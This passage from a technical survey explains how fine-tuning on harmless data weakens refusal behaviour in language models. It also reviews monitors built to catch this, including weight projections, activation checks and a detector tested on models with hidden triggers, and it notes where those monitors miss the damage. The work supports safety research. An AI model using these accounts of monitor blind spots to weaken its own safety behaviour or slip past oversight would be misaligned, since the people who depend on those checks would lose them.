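The local model had been accurate only for small parameter changes. On Qwen3-0.6B, Su and Zhang had validated it for changes of up to 0.08. The median margin was 0.71, and a parameter change of 1 typically moved a margin by 0.50. Forgetting a fact therefore required a change of about 1.4, which is about 18 times the largest change they had validated. Random variation in the training examples alone could move the parameters by about 0.77 in 40 steps, so every run left the validated range.

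### A bound on the probability of forgetting

Su and Zhang then used the local model for a more modest purpose, to put an upper limit on the chance that random variation between runs makes the model forget a fact. Let a be the distance from the fact's lowest margin in the reference run to a boundary just above zero. V is an estimate of the variance of all the random pushes added together, with a safety factor of two, and c is the largest effect one push can have. An inequality that David Freedman proved in 1975 gives the simplified bound

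P(forgetting) ≤ exp(−a² / (2(V + ca/3))).

This version uses each push's effect on the margin at the end of the run, which may differ from its effect at earlier checks. The complete bound corrects for this with a term R, the most that the changing coefficients could shift the margin at any check. It replaces a with a − R throughout the formula and gives no guarantee when R is at least as large as a.

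In an invented example with a = 0.5, V = 0.02 and c = 0.05, the simplified bound is 1.2%. If R = 0.2, the distance shrinks to 0.3 and the complete bound is 17%. Su and Zhang certified a fact as safe when its bound was below 5%, so this fact would pass only under the simplified bound.

They tested both bounds in 112 conditions, each a combination of model, data, learning rate and random seed, and nearly always with 32 test runs:

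| | Simplified bound | Complete bound |
|---|---|---|
| Facts certified | 81% | 24% |
| Conditions in which the bound failed | 14 | 0 |
| Times the model forgot a certified fact | 344 in 118,928 | 0 in 34,256 |

The last row counts every pair of a certified fact and a test run. The simplified bound failed on 34 facts, all with R ≥ a. On those facts, the final margins typically varied about 15 times as much between runs as the local model predicted. The correction works by excluding the facts for which the local model can break down, but it also excludes many safe ones, since most facts with R ≥ a survived every test run.

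The formal guarantee covers only a linear approximation of the margin, so the success on real models is an experimental result. The test in each condition was also lenient, because a fact with a bound of 5% counted as a failure only if the model forgot it in at least 8 of 32 runs. The pooled results are stronger evidence because they showed no forgetting. Su and Zhang noticed the role of R only after seeing many of the outcomes, but the complete bound also held in all 43 conditions they used to confirm it. Those conditions included only three facts on which the simplified bound failed, so they provide less evidence about where failures occur.

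Another of Su and Zhang's rules shows why a threshold needs testing on new runs. The rule compared one number per condition with a threshold of 30 to decide whether the simplified bound was safe to use there. It prevented every failure in the earlier conditions, but in the main study, which used new starting checkpoints, it failed in 5 of 31 conditions, one more than they had allowed in advance. The amount of forgetting also varied widely with the random seed. Under the same settings, the protected facts were forgotten between 0 and 210 times for a Llama model and between 0 and 233 times for a Qwen model, so a single run per setting is a poor basis for choosing a threshold.

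The measurements for the bound take as much computation as a median of 38 training runs of 40 steps, or 68 runs of 80 steps. Another option is to train the model 59 times. If it never forgets a given fact, one can conclude with 95% confidence that the chance of forgetting it is below 5%. For 80-step runs, this takes less computation than calculating the bound. Either approach makes sense only for someone who will repeat the same update many times from one checkpoint, for example to adapt a shared model for many users. Someone who needs a single run can train the model and test it.

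The bound also applies only to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), an optimiser that moves the parameters in proportion to the gradient. With Adam, the change in the margins was no longer proportional to the size of a push after about ten steps. Su and Zhang did not test full fine-tuning.

A simpler early warning is to do a short trial run and test the model directly. *TuneAhead* (2026) measures the drop in performance on an unrelated task after a few training steps, and reports that this drop predicts later damage well. De Lange and colleagues found that some of an early drop can be temporary, so it is a reason to keep testing but not necessarily to stop training.

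### What to do after an alarm

Nearly two-thirds of the alarms in the worked example are false, so the first response to an alarm should be a retention test. A short test may be enough at first. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* chose training settings for two new tasks by testing three abilities (general knowledge, mathematics and refusing harmful prompts), and its choices were the same as when it tested all nine. Three were enough because most of the abilities rose and fell together, so an ability that can decline independently of the others should be tested separately.

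If the test confirms the damage, the developer can shrink the update. Multiplying the displacement by a factor α multiplies the predicted forgetting, ½ ΔᵀHΔ, by α², so keeping 70% of the update roughly halves the damage, as long as the quadratic approximation holds. The developer can also return to the reference checkpoint and train again with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. In a tool-use experiment from *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, this lowered the new-task score by 1 point but preserved 9 more points of the old abilities. Replay is another option if old data is still available. If none of this works, the developer can reject the update and keep the last checkpoint that passed.

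In *STABLE*, Hoy and Celik (2025) automated some of these decisions. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a sequence of eight small LoRA updates, each teaching it new facts, and repeated this 12 times with different data. From the second update on, a gate measured forgetting on questions about the earlier facts. If the forgetting was within a fixed budget, the gate merged the update in full. Otherwise, it searched for the largest scale that met the budget, going no lower than a tenth of the original, and rejected the update if it found none.

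The experiments used three measures of forgetting: the drop in accuracy, the loss of confidence in the model's own answers, and KL divergence. The last two are in bits per token. The final column gives the change in accuracy from the original model, summed over the eight sets of facts.

| Measure and budget | Accepted | Shrunk | Rejected | Total change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, 10% | 51 | 33 | 0 | +0.330 |
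| Accuracy, 7% | 43 | 41 | 0 | +0.397 |
| Confidence, 0.08 | 34 | 50 | 0 | +0.216 |
| Confidence, 0.06 | 23 | 59 | 2 | +0.147 |
| KL, 0.7 | 60 | 15 | 9 | +0.154 |
| KL, 0.5 | 42 | 25 | 17 | −0.201 |

The accuracy gates did best, which is some evidence for testing the old ability directly when possible. The best total, 0.397, is an average gain of only about 5 percentage points per set of facts, and the results for individual sets were noisy. Hoy and Celik compared the gates only with one another, so their results don't show how much better a gate is than merging every update in full.

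A budget for each update also doesn't limit the total damage. With the KL budget of 0.5, the final model's divergence from the original was about 1.46, nearly three times the amount allowed for one update. Limiting the total requires a second budget, measured from the original model. *PaLoRA* (2026) calculates how much to scale each update from a forgetting budget and the rank of the earlier updates, which avoids the search but depends on a simplified model of how tasks interfere.

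Whoever runs the alarm should also test a random sample of the runs it did not flag, because testing only flagged runs shows how many alarms are false but not how many bad runs the alarm missed. The sample has to be fairly large. In the worked example, 4 of the 157 unflagged runs had severe forgetting, so a sample of 20 would probably include none.

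## How fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety behaviour

Pretraining teaches a language model to continue text, including text about how to commit fraud. Developers add safety behaviour later. In instruction tuning, the model trains on examples in which a polite refusal follows a harmful request. In reinforcement learning or DPO, it learns to favour refusals over harmful answers. Afterwards the model still contains information about fraud, but when someone asks for help with it, the reply is much more likely to begin with something like "I'm sorry" than "Sure".

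Later fine-tuning raises the probability of the answers in the new examples. If none of them is a refusal, the training loss does not reward the model for continuing to refuse, and the weights that support refusal can change. When a model loses trained safety behaviour after further training, this is called a safety regression. It can happen even with benign fine-tuning, where the data has no harmful content and nobody intends to weaken safety.

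### From Alpaca in 2023 to 100 examples in 2026

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) first showed, in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken safety behaviour. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on datasets such as Alpaca and Dolly, which contain everyday instructions with helpful answers. They gave the models 330 harmful requests in 11 categories, and GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. After one pass through Alpaca, 31.8% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers got the worst score, compared with 1.8% for the original model under a different system prompt (the developer's standing instructions).

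Refusals of requests involving malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened most consistently, so a safety test that omitted those categories would have understated the damage. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, measured how little harmless data it takes to weaken safety behaviour. They used two models, both as released and after extra safety training on 256 or about 10,000 examples. They then fine-tuned all the weights on 100 harmless examples. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each model answered, which is usually called the attack success rate even when there is no attack.

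| Model | Extra safety training | Before | After 100 Alpaca examples | After 100 Dolly examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 66.9% |
| | 256 examples | 0% | 85.7% | 71.0% |
| | 10,000 examples | 0% | 59.6% | 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 7.3% | 63.6% | 73.6% |
| | 256 examples | 0% | 72.4% | 79.6% |
| | 10,000 examples | 0% | 67.5% | 67.8% |

The models given 256 extra safety examples had a perfect score before fine-tuning, but afterwards they did worse than the released models in all four comparisons. A perfect initial score therefore doesn't show that a model will keep refusing harmful requests after fine-tuning.

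These runs took only about 25 updates, but the learning rate was 2.5 times what Guo and colleagues used for their own safety training, so the figures may be higher than a cautious developer would see. LoRA delayed the damage, with the released Llama model answering 2.4% of harmful requests after LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8% after 5,000.

Smaller experiments by Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, show how much the result depends on the model. They also fine-tuned all the weights, and another language model scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5:

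| Harmless training data | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.11 |
| Summaries of dialogues | 2.15 | 1.77 |
| 100 Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 1.76 |
| 100 school mathematics problems | 3.42 | 1.38 |

Fine-tuning on mathematics did the most damage to Qwen's safety behaviour and the least to Llama's, so a dataset that is safe for one model may not be safe for another. The damage also depends on the subject of the training data. *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning* reports that a model that had answered 4.5% of harmful requests answered 14% after benign medical training and 81% after benign financial training.

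Screening the data is only a partial solution. Guo and colleagues used two published methods to select the 100 Alpaca examples that should conflict least with safety. Llama models fine-tuned on these examples still answered between 53% and 71% of harmful requests, and in one of the six comparisons the selected examples weakened safety more than random ones did.

### Is this catastrophic forgetting?

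These results fit the definition of catastrophic forgetting, because the new training leaves out the old objective while changing the weights used for it. Replay also helps, as it does with ordinary forgetting. When Qi and colleagues mixed 250 safety examples into the Alpaca data, the share of worst-scoring answers fell from 31.8% to 21.8%, though using 1,000 examples didn't lower it further.

In these runs, the models lost refusal first and general knowledge later, which looks more like a difference in speed than in kind, even though general ability often survives. After 100 Alpaca examples, the released Qwen model's accuracy on MMLU fell only from 74.3% to 69.7%. Llama's fell from 68.6% to 55.0%, which Guo and colleagues describe as mild. But guessing scores about 25% on this test, so Llama had lost nearly a third of its advantage over guessing. After 5,000 examples, its accuracy was 28.0%.

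Other abilities can also be lost after training on only a few examples. McCloskey and Cohen's network lost the sums it had learned earlier within 15 trials. Padmanabhan and colleagues found that models tend to lose the abilities that improved most after pretraining, and refusal is one of these.

More importantly, harmless data may teach a behaviour that competes with refusal. Fine-tuning on Alpaca trains the model to answer every request, so the model may learn to comply more broadly as well as forget to refuse. Qi and colleagues suggested both catastrophic forgetting and a conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as explanations.

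Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning suppresses refusal without erasing it. Guo and colleagues passed the internal state at each layer through the output layer to see which opening words it made most likely. After benign fine-tuning, refusal words still gained strength through the later layers, but compliance words gained more. After training on 100 harmless examples, ten safety examples were enough to bring the attack success rate back to 0%. After training on 5,000, 50 were enough. Scores on multiple-choice tests mostly held up, but these tests wouldn't show whether the model had started refusing harmless requests.

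Two of their other results are weaker evidence than they seem. Starting each answer with "I'm sorry" cut one model's attack success rate from 85.7% to about 35% without changing any weights, but an answer that opens with an apology tends to continue as a refusal whether or not the model recognises the request as harmful. Copying the final layer's state from the aligned model into the fine-tuned one restored 97% of the preference for refusal words. However, a model computes its next word almost directly from that state, so nearly any difference between two models would show the same effect.

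Experiments that reset a network's classifier or briefly retrained it have shown that ordinary forgetting can also be reversible. Safety regression is therefore best treated as forgetting a behaviour while the underlying knowledge remains at least partly intact. A detector that looks for erased knowledge could easily miss this regression.

### A small share of the weights

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications*, looked for weights in Llama-2-chat models that matter for refusing harmful requests but not for ordinary tasks. Much of the refusal behaviour depended on fewer than 3% of the weights. With those weights removed, the 7B model answered nearly every harmful request, while its average accuracy on six ordinary tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% before. Removing about 2.5% of the directions in each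 weight matrix, instead of individual weights, had a similar effect.

Scoring weights for refusal alone did not achieve this separation, because the highest-scoring weights were also important for everything else. Removing them cut ordinary accuracy to about 35%.

A small total distance can accompany a large safety loss partly because the changes can be concentrated in the weights critical to safety. Suppose one fine-tuning run changes every weight by the same amount, so that the critical 3% account for 3% of the squared distance. A second run changes those weights twice as much and the rest by the same amount as the first run. The squared distance rises from 1 to 0.97 + 0.03 × 4 = 1.09, so the L2 distance rises by only about 4%. If safety depends on the critical weights alone, the quadratic estimate of the damage quadruples.

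Broad measures of a model's internal representations have the same weakness. In the medical, financial and coding experiments of *Safety-Anchored Fine-Tuning*, the average CKA similarity to the original model stayed above 0.988, on a scale where 1 means identical structure. The changes were concentrated in a few layers, mostly near the output, and occurred within the first 50 to 250 steps.

### The safe region around the aligned weights

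Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, tested how far a model's weights can move before refusal fails. They added random changes of increasing size to the weights of four aligned models and gave each altered copy 80 harmful requests. The copies refused as reliably as the originals until the changes passed a certain size, when refusal collapsed almost immediately. The researchers called the region of weights within this limit the safety basin. Scores in mathematics, history and policy, by contrast, peaked at the original weights and declined gradually as the changes grew.

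A model could therefore drift close to the edge of the safe region while still scoring perfectly on a refusal test. The distance its weights have moved is not a reliable warning, because the edge is farther away in some directions than in others. *AsFT* (2025) found that a model can move a long way along the direction in which safety training had changed the weights and stay safe, but only a short way along a direction associated with harmful behaviour. Random weight changes roughly measure the typical width of the region, but fine-tuning may move the model in a direction where the region is narrow.

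The region also depends on the system prompt, which is separate from the weights. Peng and colleagues summarise the region with a score called VISAGE, which is roughly the average percentage of harmful requests refused by randomly altered copies of the model. One version of Mistral-7B scored 74.1 with the default system prompt and 20.8 with none.

The VISAGE score is meant to predict risk before fine-tuning. Llama-2 scored higher than Vicuna, another chat model, and kept slightly more of its refusals after fine-tuning. But two models are too few to validate the score. The fine-tuning runs also used harmful data, so they don't show the path benign training takes.

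*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) measures drift by the fall in VISAGE since the start of fine-tuning. Calculating VISAGE takes far more computation than calculating a weight distance. Even with three random directions, 20 steps along each and 80 requests per step, the models must produce 4,800 answers, and this paper uses 100 directions.

### How the path might bend towards danger

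If only a few directions matter for safety, a random step in a space of billions of dimensions would almost entirely miss them. Springer and colleagues try to explain why benign fine-tuning hits them anyway. Their argument has four steps:

1. **Safety is sensitive in only a few directions.** They measure the safety loss as the drop in the log-probability of ideal safe answers. Close to the aligned checkpoint, this is about ½ ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the Fisher matrix for safety prompts. If a few sharply curved directions hold nearly all of F's curvature, a movement s along one of them costs about ½λs², where λ is the curvature there.
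2. **The first updates miss those directions.** The new task's gradient g at the aligned checkpoint has almost no component along them.
3. **Curvature bends the path.** The gradient changes as the weights move. After training for a short time t (the number of steps times the learning rate), the displacement is Δ ≈ −tg + ½t²Hg, where H is the Hessian of the new task's loss. The first term misses the sensitive directions, but Hg may not. The movement s then grows with t².
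4. **The safety loss grows with the fourth power of time.** It depends on s², and s is proportional to t², so the loss is proportional to t⁴.

A toy model with two parameters, x and y, shows how this works. Let the new task's loss be −x − xy and the safety loss be 50y². At the starting point, x = y = 0, training on the new task changes only x, which has no effect on the safety loss. But as x grows, training starts to change y as well, which raises the safety loss.

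| Training time | Distance moved | Change in y | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.0013 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.081 | 0.33 |

Each doubling of the training time roughly doubles the distance the parameters move but multiplies the safety loss by about 16. A developer who checked early would see the parameters moving steadily but almost no safety loss.

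Springer and colleagues call this degradation inevitable, but that holds only under their assumptions. The aligned model must already give ideal safe answers, or at least satisfy a weaker condition on how the safety loss rises around it. Training must follow the gradient in tiny steps, unlike Adam with a normal learning rate. Most importantly, Hg must have a component in the sensitive directions, which they assume rather than derive. If the first updates already move the parameters in those directions, the loss initially grows with t², which is faster than it otherwise would.

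The proof of the fourth-power law also has a gap. Its lower bound on the safety loss subtracts an error term that can be as large as t³, which is bigger than t⁴ for small t. Changing the toy model's safety loss to 50(y − x²/2)² shows that the gap matters. The curvature at the starting point is the same and all the conditions still hold, but training keeps y very close to x²/2. At t = 0.4 the safety loss is about 0.0005 instead of 0.33, so these conditions allow fourth-power growth but don't guarantee it.

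The experiments tested only parts of the theory. Springer and colleagues used 100 safe answers and found that a few directions held most of the Fisher matrix's curvature. Some concentration was guaranteed, because 100 examples can give at most 100 directions with any curvature. Guo and colleagues made a fairer comparison, using equal numbers of safety prompts and science questions. The strongest direction held 49% of the measured curvature for safety and 27% for science.

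They also found that benign fine-tuning increased the curvature of the safety loss 11-fold in the last layer, and they think this is why refusal is fragile. The higher curvature may instead be a result of losing refusal, since Fisher values, which estimate curvature, rise when a confident model becomes less sure of its answer.

To test whether sensitivity predicts damage, Springer and colleagues calculated an overlap score, a version of the Fisher-weighted distance that includes interactions between parameters. After full fine-tuning, the score was generally higher for models trained on harmful or deliberately bad advice than for those trained on harmless data, with one exception among the seven datasets. With LoRA there was no clear relationship, perhaps because of intruder dimensions. Calculating the score requires the fine-tuned weights, so it cannot be used to predict damage before training.

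They did not measure whether Hg points into the sensitive directions, which would take too much computation. They also did not measure whether the safety loss grows with the fourth power of time, which would be easier to check by measuring the log-probability of safe answers at several early checkpoints.

### Evidence against a single safety subspace

A detector would be simpler if safety had its own set of directions in the model's weights, so that an update damaged safety exactly when it moved the weights along them. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, looked for such a set in five Llama and Qwen models. They found the strongest directions in the weight change from each model's alignment training and compared them with updates from later training on mathematics or on harmful answers.

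Neither kind of update was concentrated in those directions. But when the researchers kept only the part of an update that lay along them, it did more to improve mathematics or increase harmfulness than an equally large part along random directions. Removing the same directions from an update trained on a mixture of the two kinds of data reduced both effects, with no special benefit for safety. The harmful update's strongest directions also overlapped more with those of the mathematics update than with those of alignment training.

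The directions that change most during alignment therefore strongly affect the model's behaviour in general, and movement along them may reflect useful learning. This doesn't contradict the 3% result, because Wei and colleagues looked for the weights that refusal depends on, while Ponkshe and colleagues studied the directions that training changes. It also doesn't rule out the sensitive directions in the fourth-power argument, which come from the Fisher matrix.

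But knowing which weights refusal depends on may not be enough either. Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety in Llama-2-7B-chat and fine-tuned the rest on harmless Alpaca examples. After 100 examples, the model answered 89% of harmful requests with about two-thirds of its weights frozen, compared with 94% with none frozen. They suggest that fine-tuning creates new routes around the old safety mechanism. A detector that measured only the frozen weights would have shown no change.

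## Watching for safety regressions during and after fine-tuning

A developer who wants to catch a safety regression can look for it in the weights, in the activations or in the model's answers. These signals require different things:

| Signal | What it requires | When it is available |
|---|---|---|
| Projection of the displacement onto a safety-related direction | Both checkpoints, and extra training runs to find the direction | At any checkpoint |
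| Risk score for each training example | The same directions, and a gradient for every example | Before training |
| Singular vectors of the weight difference | Both checkpoints and a large sample of ordinary prompts | While people use the model |
| Activation checks | The ability to read activations, suitable prompts and usually some past runs with known outcomes | At any checkpoint |
| Refusal and over-refusal tests | Test prompts and a way to grade the answers | At any checkpoint |

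Only the last row is open to someone who can query a model but doesn't have its weights.

### Projecting the weight change onto a direction

A weight distance measures how far a model's weights have moved, while a projection measures how far they have moved in one direction. If Δ is the displacement and V is a direction of length 1, the projection is the dot product Δ · V. For example, if Δ is (3, 4) and V is (1, 0), the distance is 5 and the projection is 3. Dividing the projection by the distance gives the cosine of the angle between Δ and V, here 0.6, which doesn't grow just because the weights have moved further.

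Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, trained copies of a chat model to find directions in parameter space related to safety and danger. They trained one copy to prefer safe answers using DPO, and the change in its weights gave a safety direction. They trained two others to imitate unsafe answers from two public datasets, and each gave a danger direction. To check these directions, they moved the original model's weights along each one by different amounts. The model became safer along the safety direction and less safe along the danger directions.

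They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 harmless Dolly examples and calculated the projections throughout training. Movement along both danger directions increased steadily, while movement along the safety direction stayed near zero. As the danger projection rose from 0 to 6, an automatic safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The score then dropped below 1, although the projection was growing more slowly. The danger projections also rose in the other five combinations of model and dataset, but Llama-3.1-8B lost safety at a steadier rate when trained on Alpaca. An alarm based on this projection would need a threshold well below the value at which safety collapses, which differs between models.

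These results don't show that a projection works better than plain distance, because both normally grow during training. A run on 50,000 Alpaca examples ended with a larger danger projection than a run on 3,000 (about 12 versus 8) and a much lower safety score (−0.3 versus 3.8), but its parameters probably also moved further overall. A better test would compare runs whose parameters had moved the same distance.

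The training method may also explain part of the pattern. The danger models and the harmlessly fine-tuned models all learned by imitating written answers, while the safety model learned from preferences. Some of the movement along the danger directions could therefore come from imitation in general. This is plausible because Ponkshe and colleagues found that a harmful update overlapped more with a mathematics update than with alignment training. Projecting onto a direction learned from ordinary answers would be a useful control.

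### Scoring examples before training

Wang and colleagues also use the directions to find risky examples in a harmless dataset. Their score has three steps:

1. Calculate how one gradient step on the example alone would change each weight matrix.
2. Divide that change by its norm, project it onto the matrix's danger and safety directions, and subtract the safety projection from the danger projection.
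3. Add up the differences over all the matrices.

If the gradient step for an example points along the danger direction, moving the parameters towards the dangerous model would also reduce the loss on that example. A high score therefore means, to a first approximation, that the dangerous model gives the example's answer a higher probability than the safe model does. The score works even when neither the question nor the answer contains anything a content filter would catch.

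To test the score, the researchers drew five groups of 1,000 examples, ranging from the highest-ranked to the lowest, and trained a separate model on each group. The table shows the share of harmful requests each model answered, for Dolly and one of the two danger directions.

| Model | Highest risk | Second | Third | Fourth | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 71.3% | 29.5% | 10.2% | 7.3% | 2.6% |
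| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 79.8% | 57.3% | 37.5% | 5.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 45.3% | 14.7% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 0.4% |

The share fell at every step in 10 of the 12 tests, which covered three models, two datasets and both danger directions. Rating the examples with an existing reward model is much simpler, and it separated the highest-risk and lowest-risk groups almost as well. The average gap between those groups was 44 points for the reward model, and 44 and 55 points for the two danger directions. The reward model was much worse at ordering the groups in between.

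The score also depends on how it is calculated. Without the division by the norm, examples with short answers tended to score higher, and the gap for Qwen on Dolly shrank from 69 points to 13. Calculating the gradients at a checkpoint where safety was less sensitive to movement reduced the gap from 69 points to 37.

Scores from one model can help screen training data for another. Qwen3-32B answered 28.9% of harmful requests after training on the group of data that Qwen3-8B's scores ranked as riskiest, and 2.0% after training on the safest group. But when the researchers used Qwen's scores to choose data for Llama, it answered 28% of harmful requests even after training on the lowest-risk group. A low score is a reason to prefer an example, but the trained model still needs to be tested.

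### Movement back towards earlier training

In *A Gravitational Interpretation of Fine-Tuning Reversion*, Poppi and Lukas (2026) suggest that harmless fine-tuning may carry a model back towards behaviour from a larger, earlier phase of training. Alignment training moves the model only a short way from that behaviour, so later training can easily undo the alignment. They use the model's training history to define a "reversion direction" and measure how closely the model's drift follows it. The direction is in activation space, so this check requires running the model.

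In the main experiments, the cosine between the drift and the reversion direction rose from 0.43 after the first update to 0.65 by step 20. Blocking movement along the direction changed the cosine at step 100 from 0.65 to −0.21 and cut harmfulness from 19.0% to 8.5%, with little loss of performance on the new task. This is good evidence that the direction contributes to the loss of safety, though Poppi and Lukas don't claim it is the only one that does.

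It is less clear how useful the cosine is as an alarm. It was the same at step 100 as at step 20, so it would not reveal harm that kept increasing between those steps. All 24 measured cosines were higher than 99% of those for random directions, but that is an easy standard to meet in a space with thousands of dimensions. It would be more informative to compare them with the cosines for drift from fine-tuning runs that left safety intact.

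*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a similar reversal in behaviour. Models were first trained towards a target such as safe answers, then fine-tuned on reversed or unrelated data. Their performance quickly returned to its starting level, however many steps the first stage had lasted. Even a model with longer safety training therefore needs checking after later updates.

### Using the weight difference to flag inputs

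The methods so far require someone to decide in advance which direction matters. Zhong and Raghunathan instead take the directions from the weight difference, ΔW. In each layer, they compute the singular vectors of ΔW for one attention matrix and one MLP matrix, and keep the 20 strongest output directions from each. They then run the fine-tuned model on ordinary prompts and record the lowest and highest cosine between its activations and each direction. If a later input produces a cosine outside the range for any direction, the monitor flags the input and widens that range.

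False alarms become rarer as the monitor processes more inputs. If inputs arrive in random order, the chance that the nth one sets a new minimum or maximum for a given direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the chance that the nth input causes a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A 32-layer model has 1,280 directions, so the limit is 2.6% after 100,000 ordinary inputs and 0.26% after a million. This limit doesn't hold if the kind of inputs changes, for example when a company opens its model to a new group of users.

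Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models altered to misbehave only when a hidden trigger appeared. It flagged 93% to 100% of the triggered answers in eight of nine settings and 67% in the ninth, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of ordinary inputs. On three models trained to suppress particular knowledge, it flagged 36%, 91% and 95% of the relevant answers.

This monitor may be less able to catch a safety regression caused by fine-tuning on harmless data. It works when the new behaviour has a strong direction that ordinary inputs rarely activate. If a model has become more willing to answer everything, everyday prompts may activate the corresponding direction too, so the recorded range would already include those activations.

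The same directions can help an auditor see what fine-tuning changed. Zhong and Raghunathan passed a million transcripts through three instruction-tuned models, and another language model summarised the transcripts that activated each direction most strongly or weakly. Refusals appeared in the summaries for 5.5% of the directions in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.6% of those in OLMo 7B. But the lack of a direction for a topic is weak evidence that the topic was absent from the fine-tuning data. Political content made up roughly 2% to 4% of the samples from OLMo's fine-tuning data, yet none of the summaries for OLMo's directions mentioned politics.

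*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs on the same altered models, and found that each kind missed some cases.

### Watching the activations

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, give a simple argument for watching both weights and activations. When fine-tuning changes a layer's weight matrix W by ΔW and its input a by Δa, the output changes by approximately

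ΔW·a + W·Δa.

The second term can be large even when the layer's own weights stay the same, because changes in earlier layers alter its input. Checking only the layers thought to be important for safety could therefore miss the cause. Activations on a fixed set of prompts can instead understate the effect of ΔW, which may be much larger on inputs outside that set.

In *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), Hossain, Puppala and colleagues fine-tuned three guard models on 2,000 harmless Alpaca examples. Guard models screen requests before they reach another model. The researchers measured how far the activations moved in the directions that distinguish harmful from harmless prompts. To measure geometry, meaning how the activations for different prompts are arranged relative to one another, they calculated CKA similarity to the original model and a separation score. The separation score divides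 the distance between the average harmful and average harmless activation by the spread within the two groups.

| | Granite Guardian | LlamaGuard-3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused, before and after | 85% → 0% | 5% → 15% | 35% → 5% |
| Movement of the activations | 48.6 | 46.0 | 17.2 |
| CKA similarity to the original | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Separation score, before and after | 0.68 → 0.00 | 0.62 → 0.47 | 0.97 → 1.01 |

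Hossain and colleagues conclude that geometry predicts safety more reliably than the absolute movement of activations. For example, WildGuard's activations moved least, but it lost most of its refusals. When the researchers added a penalty to protect Granite Guardian's geometry, its activations still moved by 30.4, but its CKA was 0.98 and it refused 75% of the harmful requests.

The geometric measures matched behaviour less well in the other models. LlamaGuard-3 and WildGuard had the same CKA, although LlamaGuard-3 refused more after fine-tuning and WildGuard refused less. WildGuard's separation score rose as its refusals fell. The behavioural results are also rough, because they come from a keyword search on only 20 prompts. WildGuard's apparent collapse was a drop from seven refusals to one. It did become less safe, since its attack success rate rose from 9.2% to 17.1% on larger benchmarks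 graded by another model. Granite Guardian's failure was clear from the geometric measures, but it would also have been clear from reading a few of its answers, because none was a clear refusal or a harmful reply.

*Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026), a paper from Google, describes a check that measures how well a model's activations separate harmful from harmless content, then compares the model's refusal direction with a reference. Using the separation alone, the tool classified 10 of 14 models correctly (71%). With so few models, the true accuracy could be from about 42% to 92%. Models with greater separation tended to comply with fewer harmful requests, but the correlation was only −0.55, and a rank correlation of −0.42 could have been due to chance.

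One fine-tuned model still separated harmful from harmless requests internally and kept its refusal direction, yet it complied with 97% of the harmful requests. Checking those two properties can therefore miss a loss of safety, which is particularly important when fine-tuning on harmless data. Guo and colleagues found that refusal words still gained strength inside models that had begun to comply, so a model may continue to distinguish harmful requests and answer them anyway.

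Other activation measures are promising but need more validation. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning shifted and compressed the directions for several alignment-related concepts, while reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers mostly preserved them. Larger shifts correlated with larger changes in behaviour. *Skin-Deep* (2026) proposes a score for how fragile a model's refusals are before any fine-tuning. In a test on 21 models, the score correctly identified which of the initially safe models would keep the most refusals after a small amount of LoRA training. This result doesn't show how well the score ranks the other models.

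### Monitoring seven traits during training

The most extensive test of an activation monitor concerns emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly on unrelated questions. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tracked seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

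For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that encouraged it and five that discouraged it, and combined each with 30 questions. The difference between the average activations under the two kinds of prompt gave the trait's direction. Every ten steps during fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model and measured how far the average activation had shifted along each direction. A regression model trained on earlier runs then predicted the share of misaligned answers from these seven shifts. The monitor raised an alarm if the prediction exceeded 6%.

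They tested it on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using three datasets that the regression had not seen. Of the 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous. The same test included simpler monitors, two of them based on weight distance:

| What the monitor used | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven trait scores | 1.8% | 2.0% | 0.989 |
| Total movement of the activations | 24.0% | 2.0% | 0.959 |
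| Size of the weight change in each layer | 17.1% | 10.8% | 0.937 |
| Size of the whole weight change | 50.2% | 16.7% | 0.760 |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% | 0.763 |

A single weight distance for the whole model missed half of the dangerous checkpoints. Separate distances for each layer were far more informative, so a developer who has already calculated them should not combine them into one total.

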